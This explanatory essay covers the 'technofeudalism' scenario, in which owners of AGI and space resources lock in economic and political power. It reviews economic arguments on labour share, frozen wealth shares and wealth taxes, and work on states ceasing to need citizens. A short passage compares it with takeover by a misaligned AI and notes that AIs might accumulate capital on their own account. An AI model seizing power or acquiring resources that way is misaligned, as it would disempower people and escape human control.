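# Technofeudalism and advanced AI: how control of space resources could concentrate power

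## The scenario and its name

In the technofeudal scenario, artificial intelligence does nearly all productive work, a small group of people owns or commands that AI along with the energy and matter of space, and everyone else depends on the group. In most versions, ordinary people live comfortably, perhaps better than anyone lives now, but they own nothing important, nobody needs their work, and they cannot change who is in charge.

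L Rudolf L, who writes the blog No Set Gauge, set out the economic core of the argument in a December 2024 essay on capital, AI and human ambition. A month later, the blogger Scott Alexander (2025) restated the argument in *It's Still Easier To Imagine The End Of The World*, extended it to space and called the scenario "technofeudalism". The Greek economist Yanis Varoufakis had already been using the word for several years to describe companies such as Amazon and Google, and his meaning has little to do with future AI or space.

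### The sequence, step by step

The scenario starts with artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do nearly all the work humans do, at least as well. Superintelligence, AI far more capable than the best humans at nearly every task, would speed up the later steps, but the argument does not strictly require it. Today a company has to find and pay people who can do the work it needs. After AGI it can buy computing power, robots and electricity instead. Employers stop paying people wherever a machine does the job more cheaply, even if human work remains legal. The same goes for inventing things and founding companies, which have been among the few ways for a person with no money to become rich.

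In the second step, income shifts from workers to owners of capital, meaning assets that produce income without their owner's work. Capital here is mainly computers, robots, energy and land. Economists call the workers' part of an economy's income the labour share. If machines do the work, the labour share falls towards zero and nearly all income goes to whoever owns the machines.

This need not make anyone poor, as a hypothetical example shows. Suppose an economy produces 100 units a year, of which workers get 60 and owners get 40. AGI then raises output to 1,000, of which human workers earn 10 and owners get 990. If the government takes a tenth of the owners' share and distributes it to everyone else, they have 109 units to live on instead of 60. They are better off, but 99 of those units now depend on the government continuing to distribute them.

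That would matter less if the owners still needed other people. Rulers and rich families have always relied on workers, soldiers and officials, any of whom could refuse to cooperate. Owners of AGI could give all those jobs to machines, provided the machines obey. People who worry about dangerous AI usually treat alignment, which means making AI reliably pursue the aims its developers intended, as the goal. In this scenario alignment has already succeeded, and it helps keep the owners secure because the machines never disobey or strike. Whose aims the AI pursues is a separate question. Alexander doubts that AI will end up following its own moral judgement on behalf of everybody, because a company or government always has an interest in AI that obeys it.

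In the fourth step, the owners expand beyond Earth. An economy that keeps growing eventually runs short of land and sunlight on one planet. The solar system has far more, and it is only part of the cosmic endowment, which is all the matter and energy that a civilisation starting from Earth could ever reach. Machines that can build mines, power plants and more machines could collect these resources without human settlers, so the owners would not have to persuade anyone to go. The owners might also gain a first-mover advantage, meaning that they would keep their lead because they acted first, even after others had the same technology.

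Alexander sketches several ways such people might settle space. The very rich might all live on one gated world while everyone else settles on others. Each might become the "immortal god-king" of a separate colony and compete for subjects by offering better material conditions. Or the rich might fill the galaxy with their own descendants, or with people designed to their specifications, and leave everyone else on Earth. Alexander considers most of these options benign, partly because the world has about 3,000 billionaires and the galaxy about 400 billion stars. That is more than 130 million stars per billionaire, which seems to leave plenty of room. But people can claim a star without living near it, and 3,000 people with obedient machines could in principle claim all of them. Alexander also expects the descendants in the last scenario to be roughly equal in wealth, which is plausible, but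 that equality would not extend to anyone outside the ruling families.

The final step is lock-in, a situation that is practically impossible to reverse. Older elites lost their position through revolutions, military defeats, incompetent heirs and clever upstarts. In the technofeudal scenario, an upstart has nothing to offer that a machine cannot supply, and the owners may not die if AI brings a cure for ageing. If everyone invests with equally good AI advice, all fortunes grow at the same rate and each person's share of the total does not change. Some writers use the term "permanent underclass" for people who start the AGI era without capital and can never gain any standing, however well they live.

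The sequence can break at several points. AGI could wipe out wages while the public owns the machines, in which case the income would not go to a small group. Or a few owners could dominate Earth but have no way to enforce property rights several light years away.

### How the name reached AI

L Rudolf L's essay is mostly about social mobility. Its best case, which Alexander quotes at length, is "a more unequal, unprecedentedly static, and much richer Norway", with AI in place of oil. In it, everyone has a high standard of living and may live forever, but the only ambitions left are local and social. Anyone who matters owes it to something they or a relative did before AGI, such as an uncle's work on the technical staff at OpenAI.

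The label comes from Alexander, although he was not convinced by the scenario. He listed eight reasons for doubt, including human extinction, government taxation and people moving into virtual worlds, and concluded that the "technofeudalism argument" was less compelling than it first looked. He still took it seriously enough to ask how to prevent it. OpenAI had originally capped its investors' profits at 100 times their stake, with the rest going to a nonprofit, and Alexander thought that investors on those terms would not get enough to become "technofeudalist barons". He was alarmed by the company's plan to drop the arrangement.

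By 2026 the idea had moved into policy proposals. In July of that year the AI Futures Project published *AI 2040: Plan A*, a scenario offered as a recommendation, in which the American and Chinese governments act together to delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. Rodriguez and Cox summarise the group's previous scenario, *AI 2027*, as ending in either human extinction or an irreversible concentration of power, and they describe the new plan as an attempt to spread the technology's power widely and keep the process reversible. The word "techno-feudalism" appears in a companion essay, *Introducing Plan A*, where Alexander (2026) lists it with mass immiseration and doomsday as things good AI forecasters might warn voters about. He also writes of "permanent techno-oligarchy". Alexander contributed some text to the plan but presents the essay as his own opinion, without the group's endorsement,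 so the vocabulary is his, though the fear of a few people holding all the power appears in both the essay and the plan.

### Varoufakis and the platforms

The word has a separate history on the left. The economist Cédric Durand published a French book on techno-feudalism in 2020, and the American writer Joel Kotkin warned of a coming "neo-feudalism" the same year. In *Techno-Feudalism Is Taking Over*, Varoufakis (2021) argued that capitalism was giving way gradually, much as feudalism once had, without a revolution. His book *Technofeudalism* followed in 2023.

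Varoufakis's central concept is cloud capital, which *Palantir and the New Order* (2026) defines as networked algorithmic machines that give their owners remarkable powers to modify people's behaviour. In his account, cloud capital makes no goods, unlike an ordinary machine such as a loom. For example, a customer who uses Amazon's voice assistant Alexa for small errands teaches it what she likes, and she comes to trust it because its advice is useful. Eventually it recommends an electric bicycle, and she buys one with a click. Amazon did not make the bicycle, but it keeps up to 40 per cent of the price. Varoufakis calls this payment cloud rent, by analogy with the rent a landowner collects for letting someone use the land. He calls the manufacturers who must pay it vassals, and the users, whose posts, reviews and clicks improve the system for free, "cloud serfs".

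Many Marxists rejected the technofeudal hypothesis, and Varoufakis (2026) answers them in *The Marxist Case for the Technofeudal Hypothesis*. Evgeny Morozov, a critic of the technology industry, argues that Google is a regular capitalist firm because it produces search results with enormous capital investment. The writer Henry Snow objects that platform users, unlike serfs, can leave and do so all the time. Leelatham, in *The Digital Veil*, maintains that Marx's law of value still applies to the digital economy. Geoff Mann worries about the political effect of declaring capitalism dead, since people could then no longer blame it for the misery it still produces.

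Varoufakis replies to Morozov that a commodity is something people exchange in a market, and that nobody buys a search result. To Snow he replies that users are formally free to leave but lose something by leaving, and that they add to that loss with every review and rating they post. He denies that history is returning to the Middle Ages, describes the big technology firms as being as ruthlessly capitalist as Ford or Edison, and accepts that calling the change a transformation within capitalism is defensible. The remaining dispute is largely about classification. Morozov considers the firms capitalist because of how they invest, while Varoufakis focuses on how they get paid, which he considers rent. He admits that company accounts lump profits and rents together, so measurement will not settle the dispute soon.

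His essay does contain one idea that bears directly on AGI. In its appendix Varoufakis models the relation between platforms and the rest of the economy with a pair of equations. Let π be the profit rate in ordinary industry and ρ the rate at which platform owners extract rent relative to what they spend. Then

dπ/dt = α(ρ − ρ\*)

dρ/dt = β(π\* − π)

where ρ\* and π\* are thresholds and α and β set the speed of adjustment. When cloud rents are high, owners of ordinary capital convert some of it into cloud capital, and profits recover for those who remain. When profits are high, there is already too much cloud capital and rents fall. The two rates chase each other in a cycle, like the numbers of a predator and its prey. Varoufakis then argues that both thresholds sink as cloud capital accumulates, which drags profits and rents down towards zero. He estimates none of this from data, and the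 appendix is careless in places. It gives the first link as a fall in profits in the text and as a rise in the equation.

Varoufakis's theory rests on the Marxist premise that only human labour creates value. It treats platform owners as parasites who bring about their own collapse, because the workers they live on produce less and less for them to take. The AGI scenario assumes the opposite, that machines can produce everything without people, so the owners can carry on indefinitely. Accepting one account is therefore no particular reason to accept the other.

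### A model of ownership after AGI

*Techno-Feudalism and the Rise of AGI*, by the Newcastle economist Stiefenhofer (2025), may be the first academic paper to develop the term for AGI in any detail. It does not cite Varoufakis. Stiefenhofer uses "techno-feudalism" to mean an economy in which ownership of AGI capital determines economic power, which is close to the second step of the sequence above.

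Stiefenhofer measures the change with a "power shift" index:

S = (w·L_AGI + r·K_AGI) / Y

Here L_AGI is the amount of work AGI does and w what that work earns, K_AGI is AGI capital and r its return, and Y is total income. An S of 0 means that everything goes to human workers and conventional capital, and an S of 1 that everything goes to AGI. He calculates the index for ten production functions, the formulas economists use to relate inputs to output. The best known is the Cobb-Douglas function:

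Q = A · L^α · L_AGI^β · K^γ · K_AGI^δ

Q is output, A a constant, L human labour and K conventional capital. The exponents measure how strongly output responds to each input. In this case the index reduces to (β + δ) / (α + β + γ + δ), which depends only on the exponents, so adding more AGI does not change it. Stiefenhofer's simulations fix α at 0.55 and γ at 0.4, and raise β from 0.3 to 0.85 and δ from 0.35 to 0.75. With those values, AGI's share of income rises from about 41 to 63 per cent, before he rescales the index. He gives no data source for the values, and the simulated shift of power results from his choice to raise β and δ.

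Another problem is that he counts Cobb-Douglas among the cases in which AGI can replace human labour entirely, but under that formula output is zero without human labour (L), however much AGI there is. AGI can do everything if the production function simply adds the inputs together, but if it requires them in fixed proportions, human work becomes the bottleneck and keeps its wage. Stiefenhofer sensibly concludes that the outcome depends on how easily machines substitute for people and on policy, and he proposes taxes, a universal dividend and cooperative ownership.

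A larger problem is that the index measures machines' income but not who receives it. If every citizen held an equal share in all AGI, S could be close to 1, yet nobody would call the result feudal. The paper is therefore informative about the labour share but offers very little evidence on whether a small class of owners would dominate everyone else.

### How feudal would it be?

Historians argue about whether medieval Europe had a single feudal system, but the textbook picture has four features that can be used to test whether the term "technofeudalism" fits. A lord's property came with political authority over the people on it. Status passed from parent to child. The lord lived on rent, paid in money, crops or labour. The lord and his dependants had obligations to each other.

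Feudalism joined property with government, which fits the AGI scenario well, at least away from Earth. A medieval lord could try his tenants in his own court, whereas a modern employer can dismiss workers but cannot try or imprison them. Marxist historians see this separation of economic and political power as a mark of capitalism, and Varoufakis believes technology companies are already undoing it. The separation would mean little in a space settlement where one owner controls the air, the power supply and the security robots. On Earth, it depends on whether states remain more than the owners' agents. Alexander thinks it fairly likely that they will and that voters would then tax the fortunes away.

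Inherited status fits the feudal comparison even better, as the example of the uncle at OpenAI suggests. The mechanism differs, since serfs were legally unfree, while the poor in this scenario might have full legal equality but no way to move up. If the first owners never die, they keep their rank themselves instead of passing it to heirs, which makes the hierarchy more rigid than the medieval one.

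The scenario partly matches feudalism on rent. The owner of an asteroid or a star could charge others to use it, which is rent in the old sense. But the payers would have to be other owners. People without wages or capital could pay only with what the owners or the state had given them, so charging them rent would just return the owners' own money. Most of an AGI owner's income would come from what the machines produce. Varoufakis's platforms resemble a manor more than the AGI economy does in this respect, because they collect from people who work for a living.

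The comparison with feudalism fails on mutual obligation. A peasant owed his lord labour and dues, and the lord owed him protection and the use of land. Lords often behaved badly, but they had a practical reason to meet their obligations, since land yielded nothing without people to work it. They poached peasants from one another by offering better terms, and competition increased when the Black Death killed much of the workforce, despite laws that tied peasants to the land. Varoufakis cites this history to show that lords were rivals, but it also shows that peasants had bargaining power. The owner of AGI does not need his peasants, so he neither exploits them nor has to listen to them, which makes them closer to pensioners than to serfs. Alexander's god-kings do compete for subjects, but they would want them for company or prestige, and a ruler can lose interest in company.

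### Neighbouring futures

The technofeudal scenario differs from similar bad futures, such as dictatorship. A dictatorship puts one person in charge and doesn't require private fortunes. In the technofeudal scenario, a group of possibly thousands of people holds power through what they own, and they may well distrust each other. Elections could continue but would decide little. The scenario could turn into a dictatorship if one owner got far enough ahead of the others to take what they have.

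The oil-rich state is a closer comparison, because a government funded by oil needs less from its citizens than one funded by taxing their wages. But such a state still buys food, weapons and engineering skill from abroad, and it depends on human soldiers and police. Its citizens can sometimes emigrate, and its oil eventually runs out. The owners in the technofeudal scenario would have no outside world to trade with or lose people to, and their resources would last for billions of years. Norway is also an overly optimistic example, since it was a democracy long before it found oil.

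AI takeover is a different scenario, because a misaligned AI that seized power would disempower the billionaires along with everyone else. *Extreme power concentration*, by the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, treats AI takeover and the concentration of power among humans as separate problems and ranks AI takeover first. It also notes that some of the same dynamics could let either misaligned systems or the humans controlling AI systems seize power. Its category of power concentration is broader than technofeudalism, since it would include a general who used AI to stage a coup but owned no data centres. The line between human and AI rule could blur in practice, because owners who left every decision to their AI for a few centuries might keep their legal title but little actual control.

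## Why owning AI could fix the distribution of wealth

The economic argument for the technofeudal scenario starts with AI and robots becoming able to do any work a person can do. Nearly all income then goes to the owners of capital, and good AI investment advice gives every owner about the same rate of return. Since nobody can earn a fortune by working or invest better than anyone else, each person's share of the world's wealth stays the same from then on.

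In *Capital in the 22nd Century* (2025), the economist Philip Trammell and the technology podcaster Dwarkesh Patel go further and argue that the richest would keep pulling ahead. Their essay set off a dispute among economists in January 2026. It starts from the French economist Thomas Piketty's 2013 argument that wealth concentrates over the generations because the rich save more and earn higher returns, until a war or a spendthrift heir interrupts the process. Trammell and Patel think Piketty was wrong about the past but will probably be right about the future, because machines may no longer need workers.

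### When the labour share falls

A carpenter gains a lot from a first hammer and very little from a third. If the rich keep accumulating hammers, each hammer earns less and the people who can swing them earn more, which is why accumulation has tended to limit itself.

Economists measure this effect with the elasticity of substitution, σ. It is the percentage by which firms raise the ratio of capital to labour they use when wages rise by 1 per cent relative to the cost of capital. If σ is constant,

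capital income / labour income = c · (K/L)^((σ − 1)/σ)

where K is the amount of capital, L the amount of labour and c a constant. When σ is below 1, the exponent is negative and owners' share of income shrinks as capital accumulates. When σ is exactly 1, the shares never change. Above 1, owners' share grows with every machine they add.

In the earlier economy of 100 units, workers received 60 and owners 40. If capital grows a hundredfold while the workforce stays the same, the owners' share falls below 1 per cent when σ is 0.5. When σ is 2, the labour share falls from 60 to 13 per cent, but output rises to about 2,100 units, so workers receive about 276, more than four times as much as before. The podcast Justified Posteriors similarly concluded that with AGI, real wages could rise even as the labour share collapses.

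Past evidence puts σ below 1. Trammell and Patel cite a review of 2,419 estimates from 77 studies, which found that capital does not easily replace labour in the United States. They add that inventors mostly try to save labour, which suggests that labour is the scarce input. But these estimates describe machines that people have to build, run and repair. Trammell and Patel expect σ to rise above 1 once robots can do all of that work themselves. Owners could gain well before then. Moll, Rachel and Restrepo argue in *Uneven Growth* (2021) that automation raises inequality partly by raising the income from capital.

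In *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?*, the economist Brian Albrecht (2026) accepts that the labour share could fall a long way but doubts that it would reach zero. He writes that it could if machines were perfect substitutes for people, or if σ were merely above 1 and capital grew without limit. Capital can grow without limit only if the return on the next machine always exceeds the rate at which machines lose value plus the reward savers demand for waiting. AI hardware loses value quickly because better hardware replaces it. If it loses 30 per cent a year and savers want 3 per cent, the next machine must earn more than 33 per cent a year, however many already exist. If the return drops below that, accumulation stops, and capital's share might settle at 70 or 80 per cent.

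Albrecht overstates what the first route requires when he says that perfect substitution makes labour worthless. A person could still earn whatever it costs to have a robot do the same job. Labour's share of income vanishes because the number of robots keeps growing while the number of people does not. On the second route, a return of 33 per cent is high by today's standards but not for a factory that can build a copy of itself within a year. Such growth cannot last forever, as Albrecht rightly insists, because land and energy run short. However, his basic model divides all income between workers and owners of capital, with no separate share for the owners of energy, who would gain if an energy shortage stopped the machines from multiplying. Trammell and Patel put the share of income paid for natural resources at no more than about 5 per cent today, and expect it to approach 100 per cent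 if solar panels and robot factories ever fill the world.

Tyler Cowen makes a different objection in Marginal Revolution's *Taxation in a strong AI world* (2026). He imagines a villain, Simon Legree, whose AI can produce the whole world's output from a single watt. If Legree hoards the output, he makes no profit. To sell it, he has to lower prices until other people can afford it, so most of the gains will not stay with capital. Cowen also doubts that capital will be a near-perfect substitute for labour soon. His example is a good reason to expect cheap goods, which make any income go further, but buyers still need an income. Those without wages must be other owners or people living on benefits or charity, and lower prices do not give them a share of the machines.

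Garett Jones, another economist, goes further. Marginal Revolution's *The wisdom of Garett Jones* (2026) reports his two cases in which capital's share of income falls to zero. In one, production always requires both people and machines, and people collect all the income because they are scarce. In the other, AGI amounts to a vast supply of additional workers, and capital becomes so abundant that it is free. Cowen describes these as thought experiments, not predictions. In the second case, if machine work is free and human work is a perfect substitute for it, human work must be free too. Income would then go to the owners of whatever was still scarce.

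### Work that people want from people

A simpler reason the labour share might hold up is that people sometimes want a service because a person provides it. Alex Imas, director of AGI economics at Google DeepMind, calls such services the relational sector. It includes ballet dancers, and also doctors if patients will pay more for a human to explain a diagnosis after machines have done everything else. In a June 2026 discussion with Patel, Imas described an experiment in which people offered real money for an art print. They valued a unique print much more if a person had made it than if AI had. When the experimenters said there were 500 copies, offers for the human-made print fell a lot, but offers for the AI print did not change.

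Trammell analyses the idea in Forethought's *Is labor a luxury in the long run?* (2026). Suppose a person's satisfaction u depends on machine-made goods K and human services L:

u = 10(1 − e^(−K)) + (1 − e^(−L))

Machine goods can give a person at most 10 units of satisfaction, and human services at most 1, however much the person consumes. Even so, the labour share of income rises towards 1 if capital (K) keeps growing while labour (L) stays fixed. An extra machine-made good soon adds almost no satisfaction, and the price of these goods eventually falls faster than their quantity rises, so people end up spending nearly all their money on human services.

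Trammell does not expect this to happen, because the formula treats everything machines make as a single product, while inventors keep creating new things to buy. An economist in Mongolia in the year 1000 could have predicted that people would eventually have enough horses, cheese and yurts and would spend the rest of their money on singers, without foreseeing cars or smartphones. Coca-Cola Original's share of American soda sales fell from over half in 1940 to less than a fifth now, even though its maker controls the supply, because competitors kept inventing other drinks. Human services also take up the customer's time, so if machine entertainment becomes good enough, many people might not attend a human concert even for free.

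Some people always want more capital, whether to explore the universe or just to be the richest. They will tend to save the most and eventually own the most, so their tastes will shape a growing share of spending. Patel adds that machines have no reason to hire a barista. Money leaves the human economy whenever people buy machine-made goods, and it may not come back.

Trammell concludes that demand for human services will probably slow the fall of the labour share without reversing it. He may well be right, but he argues mostly from analogy, and Imas points out that economists lack the data to say how much people would pay to keep a human involved. These services also start from a small base, since arts, entertainment and recreation make up 1.1 per cent of American output, and wages in that sector less than 0.6 per cent. Even a high labour share could go mostly to a few stars, which would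 leave almost everyone else no better able to build up savings.

### How the shares freeze

Suppose that wages have become a negligible part of income and that, as in Alexander's account, every owner earns the same return r. If they all reinvest the same fraction s of it, each fortune W grows by the same factor:

W next year = W this year × (1 + s·r)

If one person has $1 billion, another has $50,000, and both fortunes double every year for ten years, they grow to about $1 trillion and $51 million. The second person is then rich by any present standard, but the first still has 20,000 times as much, and anyone who started with nothing still has nothing.

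Wages prevent this today. If the owner of $50,000 earns 5 per cent on it and also saves $10,000 from a salary, she ends the year with 25 per cent more than she started with. No salary could make that much difference to a billionaire. Small fortunes can grow faster than large ones because their owners can add savings from wages, and full automation would end that advantage.

The frozen distribution would probably be more unequal than the present one. Inequality is usually measured by the Gini coefficient, which is 0 if everyone has the same amount and 1 if one person has everything. Trammell and Patel give American figures of 0.42 for income before redistribution and 0.75 for wealth. The wealth of ordinary families consists largely of their homes, which are of little use to an economy of robots. The price of a median American house would buy more than 400 acres of pasture in Montana, so most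 of that price is for the building and the neighbourhood rather than the land itself. Company shares should do much better, and the richest 1 per cent of American households own 54 per cent of the publicly traded shares held by households, while the bottom half own 1 per cent.

On this basis, Trammell and Patel suggest that the income Gini might settle at about 0.95 if everyone faces the same tax rate, saves the same fraction, earns the same return and suffers no sudden losses. The highest national figure on record is 0.63, in South Africa in 2014.

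### Why the gap could keep growing

Trammell and Patel do not expect savings rates or returns to be equal. Small differences in saving have large effects when returns are high. If two owners start with the same amount and earn 100 per cent a year, and one reinvests 95 per cent of the income while the other reinvests half, their fortunes grow by factors of 1.95 and 1.5 each year. After ten years the first has (1.95/1.5)^10, or about 14 times as much as the second. With a return of only 5 per cent, the same habits would put the first just 24 per cent ahead. In the past, heavy saving by the rich would have pushed returns down and wages up, but that correction disappears when machines can run without workers.

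This directly favours savers rather than the rich. If the owner of $50,000 reinvested 95 per cent and the billionaire only half, she would catch up in about 38 years. But she would have to live on $2,500 in the first year, whereas a billionaire who reinvested 95 per cent would have $50 million to spend. A generous public payment would make saving easier for her. Trammell and Patel doubt that the cost of necessities explains most of the historical difference in saving rates, since these keep rising with income even among people who could easily afford to save. Whatever the reason for the difference, if some people persistently save more than others, they end up with most of the wealth.

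Richer investors may also earn higher returns. Piketty found that between 1980 and 2010 the largest American university endowments earned more than smaller ones, which he attributed to better managers and a wider choice of investments. Many of the fastest-growing companies are private, so ordinary savers cannot buy their shares. The privately held part of American corporate capital has grown from 8 to 19 per cent since 2000. Trammell and Patel expect this to continue if companies' value depends increasingly on secret technology that only large investors can pay to examine. Extreme inequality would reinforce the trend, because companies list their shares to reach more investors and would have little reason to do so if a few people had nearly all the money.

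However, savers can buy shares in a public company that owns part of a private one, such as Microsoft, which owns part of OpenAI. AI might also make private companies easier to value and small savings easier to pool. Trammell and Patel accept that this could narrow the gap but doubt it would close the gap completely. The premise of equal returns is therefore the weakest part of the frozen-shares argument, and if it is false, ordinary savers are likely to lose ground.

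Owners who get equally good advice must also decide how much risk to take. Under the Kelly rule, an investor maximises the expected logarithm of wealth, which means growing fast without making bets that could wipe out the fortune. Under idealised conditions, people who invest roughly this way eventually own almost everything. Their heirs could still waste the money, so Trammell and Patel expect owners to put more of it into trusts that limit what heirs can spend. Foundations could do well for the same reason. American foundations must normally spend at least 5 per cent of their assets each year, but this would barely slow their growth if returns were many times higher.

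Income gaps between countries would also become harder to close. Poor countries have been able to grow quickly by importing equipment for workers who had too little of it. If machines can work without people, each country's income per person would stay roughly in proportion to the capital it started with. Oil or minerals would help a few countries, but natural resources account for a small share of world income, and foreigners own much of the resource wealth in poor countries.

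### Large families and late arrivals

Family size has broken up many fortunes. A tycoon with four children leaves each a quarter, and if they also have four children, each grandchild gets a sixteenth. Alexander suggests that this would matter less when returns are very high, since heirs could quickly earn back what they lost in the division. They would regain the absolute wealth, but because everyone else's wealth is growing just as fast, an heir to a quarter of a fortune would still hold only a quarter of its original share of the world's wealth.

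The better answer to the objection is that dividing a fortune among descendants gives nothing to outsiders. Ignoring growth, splitting $1 billion into $50,000 shares would take about seven generations of four children each, and all the money would still be in one family. If the owners never die, their children may inherit nothing. Alexander imagines that artificial wombs and robot nannies could let some billionaires have thousands of children, but other billionaires would keep their fortunes whole, and those fortunes would then be the largest. Trammell and Patel similarly expect patient savers, rather than large families, to end up with most of the wealth unless governments cap inequality. A cap would shift the advantage to families with many children.

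Alexander's point about generations is harder to answer. Suppose everyone receives $50,000 a year from the government and investments grow a thousandfold in a year. Someone who invests half of the first payment has $25 million a year later, while a friend who spent it all has only the next $50,000. A person born centuries later would start with the same $50,000, when many others had been investing since the payments began. The gap between old and young might then be wider than the gap between billionaires and everyone else.

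Trammell and Patel describe something similar in their essay. At present, young people save part of their wages and accumulate capital as they age, which lets each generation catch up with its parents. Without wages, the young would depend on what their elders give them. If people live much longer and pass on their wealth only at death, a person might be poor for most of their life and enormously rich at the end.

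This objection weakens the simple picture of a fixed ruling class, since anyone alive at the start who saved a little could end up far richer than most later people. But it does not restore mobility, because with a thousandfold annual return, someone who starts saving a year late is a thousand times behind and never catches up. Much also depends on Alexander's assumption that the payment stays at $50,000 while the economy grows enormously. If the payment grew in line with total wealth, a newcomer's first payment would be as large a share of the economy as anyone else's had been.

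### What the essay takes for granted

Trammell and Patel's conclusion follows almost directly from its premises, but the premises are more doubtful, and the essay leaves several of them unstated. The conclusion requires that people survive the arrival of AI that can outperform them at everything, continue to own the capital, and be able to direct investment advisers far more capable than they are. It also requires somebody to enforce property rights of any size, up to whole galaxies.

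The assumption about ownership creates a problem for the essay's own reasoning. Trammell and Patel say that wealth goes to those who start out richest, save most and invest for long-run growth. An AI that could own property might start with little, but it could reinvest nearly everything because it would not need to spend on luxuries. If the law allowed AIs to hold capital on their own account, their wealth could outgrow that of billionaires for the same reason that thrifty billionaires' wealth outgrows everyone else's. The researcher Jan Kulveit, commenting on the essay, expects the human share of capital to fall to roughly zero. The frozen-shares argument cannot establish that human ownership would survive at all.

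Equal returns also depend on the assumption that a small client's AI adviser serves her as well as a billionaire's serves him, and a client who cannot follow its reasoning has no easy way to check. Property rights are less secure than the arithmetic implies, too. Trammell and Patel themselves want governments to tax large fortunes heavily, so how much the owners keep is partly a political choice.

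### What a wealth tax would do

A modest tax would be enough to stop the shares from freezing, at least under the conditions that are supposed to freeze them. For a made-up case, suppose that everyone earns the same return and reinvests all of it. The government takes 2 per cent of all wealth each year and hands it out in equal amounts. Let x be a person's wealth divided by the average. Then

x next year = 0.98 · x + 0.02

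and therefore

(x − 1) next year = 0.98 · (x − 1)

Everyone's relative distance from the average shrinks by 2 per cent a year and halves in about 34 years. The return on wealth doesn't affect this rate, because it multiplies each fortune and the average equally. The tax therefore works as fast in an economy that doubles every year as in one that barely grows. Alexander, borrowing from Piketty, writes that taxes high enough to push the return on wealth below the rate of growth would eventually make everyone equal. In this example any tax is high enough, because total wealth grows at the return before tax and each fortune grows at the return after tax.

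People with nothing get close to the average much sooner than the richest owners do. A person who starts with nothing has half the average after 34 years. An owner who starts with 20,000 times the average still has 10,000 times it then, and would need about 490 years to come down to twice the average. The recipients also have to invest the money, because if they spend it, they live better but gain no lasting share.

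Unequal saving changes the result. If the average fortune grows by 50 per cent a year and one owner's grows by 95 per cent, as in the earlier example, the faster owner will keep pulling away from the average unless the tax is at least about 23 per cent. This is why Trammell and Patel want a tax whose rate rises with wealth. They think a global progressive tax on capital is essentially the only way to keep inequality from becoming extreme.

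Economists' main worry is that such a tax would slow growth. Cowen quotes the economist Tom Holden, who points out that when capital is almost the only input to production, taxing it lowers the growth rate, whereas today it lowers only the level of output. Trammell and Patel agree and would accept slower growth. In the 2 per cent example, growth doesn't slow, because owners reinvest as much as before and recipients save everything they get. In practice, the size of the slowdown would depend on how much less owners reinvested and how much of the money recipients spent.

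Albrecht argues that workers would bear the tax. Savers who cannot get a minimum return after tax spend their money instead, so fewer machines are built, workers have less equipment and wages fall. A worldwide tax would stop owners from moving capital abroad but not from consuming it. The easier it is to replace workers with machines, the more strongly investment responds to the tax, so the conditions that make Trammell and Patel worry about inequality also make their remedy more harmful. This is a serious argument against bringing in the tax while most people still live on wages, but it weakens as the labour share of income falls. If wages made up only 5 per cent of all income, workers would have little left to lose in wages and could receive the tax revenue.

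Other taxes would do less damage, but they address income rather than ownership. In a note added to their essay, Trammell and Patel say that a flat consumption tax, with the revenue paid out equally, would not discourage saving in an economy driven by capital alone. Bond and Kremens (2023), in *Income and inequality under asymptotically full automation*, favour a tax-funded basic income. Either could give everyone plenty to live on. But if large fortunes earn higher returns, a few people could still end up owning all the capital under a flat consumption tax, and the technofeudal scenario is mainly about what such owners could do with it.

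High returns would also make a wealth tax easier to avoid. Suppose an investor has equal amounts of capital in two countries, and one raises its tax. If she leaves her existing machines where they are and puts all new investment in the other country, she will have twice as much capital there as in the first country after around a decade at a 5 per cent return, or in less than a year at 100 per cent. Robot factories would not have to be near skilled workers, and Trammell and Patel expect that new technology may let large amounts of capital operate in international waters or in space, outside any country's jurisdiction. Enforcing the tax would be harder than calculating it. Governments would have to find the capital and collect from its owners, and voters without capital would need enough influence to make governments do so.

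## How most people could lose political influence

The influence of voters without capital would depend on why governments listen to citizens now. Full automation might change little if politicians listen because they have to win elections. But if they listen mainly because the state needs people's work, taxes and military service, citizens could lose most of their influence without any change to the constitution.

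Owners of AI could come to rule in two ways. Governments might gradually stop needing their citizens, or a small group might use AI to seize power. In both cases, as *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out, an argument for permanent disempowerment must show that power would become concentrated and also explain why the available means of correcting this would fail.

### What states need people for

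*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes explicit and implicit ways in which people keep institutions working in their interest. People act explicitly when they vote, strike, boycott a company or choose what to buy. They also exert implicit pressure without anyone deciding to, because institutions run on human work and thought and would damage themselves by neglecting people too badly. This pressure is easy to overlook because no society has ever been without it.

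A government funded by taxes on wages does better when its people are healthy, educated and productive. A government that may have to fight a war also needs willing soldiers. Kulveit and colleagues cite the historian Charles Tilly's argument that such needs pushed states to become more responsive to their people. Officials and police officers can refuse an order or carry it out badly. Even a totalitarian ruler has to staff a security service, and he takes a risk if he mistreats the population its members come from.

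AI could replace people in all these roles. Companies that use it would pay the taxes, autonomous weapons would do the fighting, and software would run the ministries. Some of this has already begun. *From Democracies to Autocracies* (2026) describes a dramatic fall in the money and labour needed for mass surveillance, though it does not present AI as the origin of authoritarian practices. Secret police who once relied on large networks of informers could use cameras and a data centre instead.

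### The intelligence curse

*The Intelligence Curse* (Drago and Laine, 2025) builds a theory of incentives on this dependence. Rudolf Laine blogs as L Rudolf L, and his essay on capital and ambition became one of the chapters. Drago and Laine argue that powerful organisations look after ordinary people for two reasons: people bring in taxes or profits, and they can threaten an organisation's hold on power by voting or revolting. States build schools because educated workers pay more tax. Technology companies do their engineers' laundry because the engineers could leave for a competitor.

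Drago and Laine expect AGI to make governments behave like rentier states, which live on income from a resource such as oil instead of taxing their citizens. AGI takes enormous capital to develop, a few companies and countries are likely to control it, and its owners can earn money without employing many people. A government that lived on taxes from those companies would get no financial return from paying for schools, even if parents still wanted human teachers.

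Drago and Laine suggest that tax records could give an early sign of the curse. In 2022, corporate taxes provided 11.5 per cent of government revenue in the average member of the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. Oil provides about 30 per cent in Norway and 75 per cent in Saudi Arabia. The sign would be taxes on AI companies, and on the firms that use their systems, reaching shares in other countries similar to those of oil in Norway and Saudi Arabia.

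They expect AI to weaken citizens more than oil has, partly because an oil state has a reason to develop other industries before the oil runs out, while a state that relied on AI for its income would have no such reason.

Competition between states could make matters worse. Drago and Laine draw on work by McInnes and colleagues for an example from ancient warfare. Bronze was scarce, so the small elite who could fight with bronze weapons ruled. Iron was common enough to arm large infantry forces, and power and wealth spread more widely. Robot armies could reverse that change, and a state that kept relying on human soldiers out of principle might lose to one that used robots. Drago and Laine also worry that a country that taxed AI to pay everyone a basic income would fall behind its rivals.

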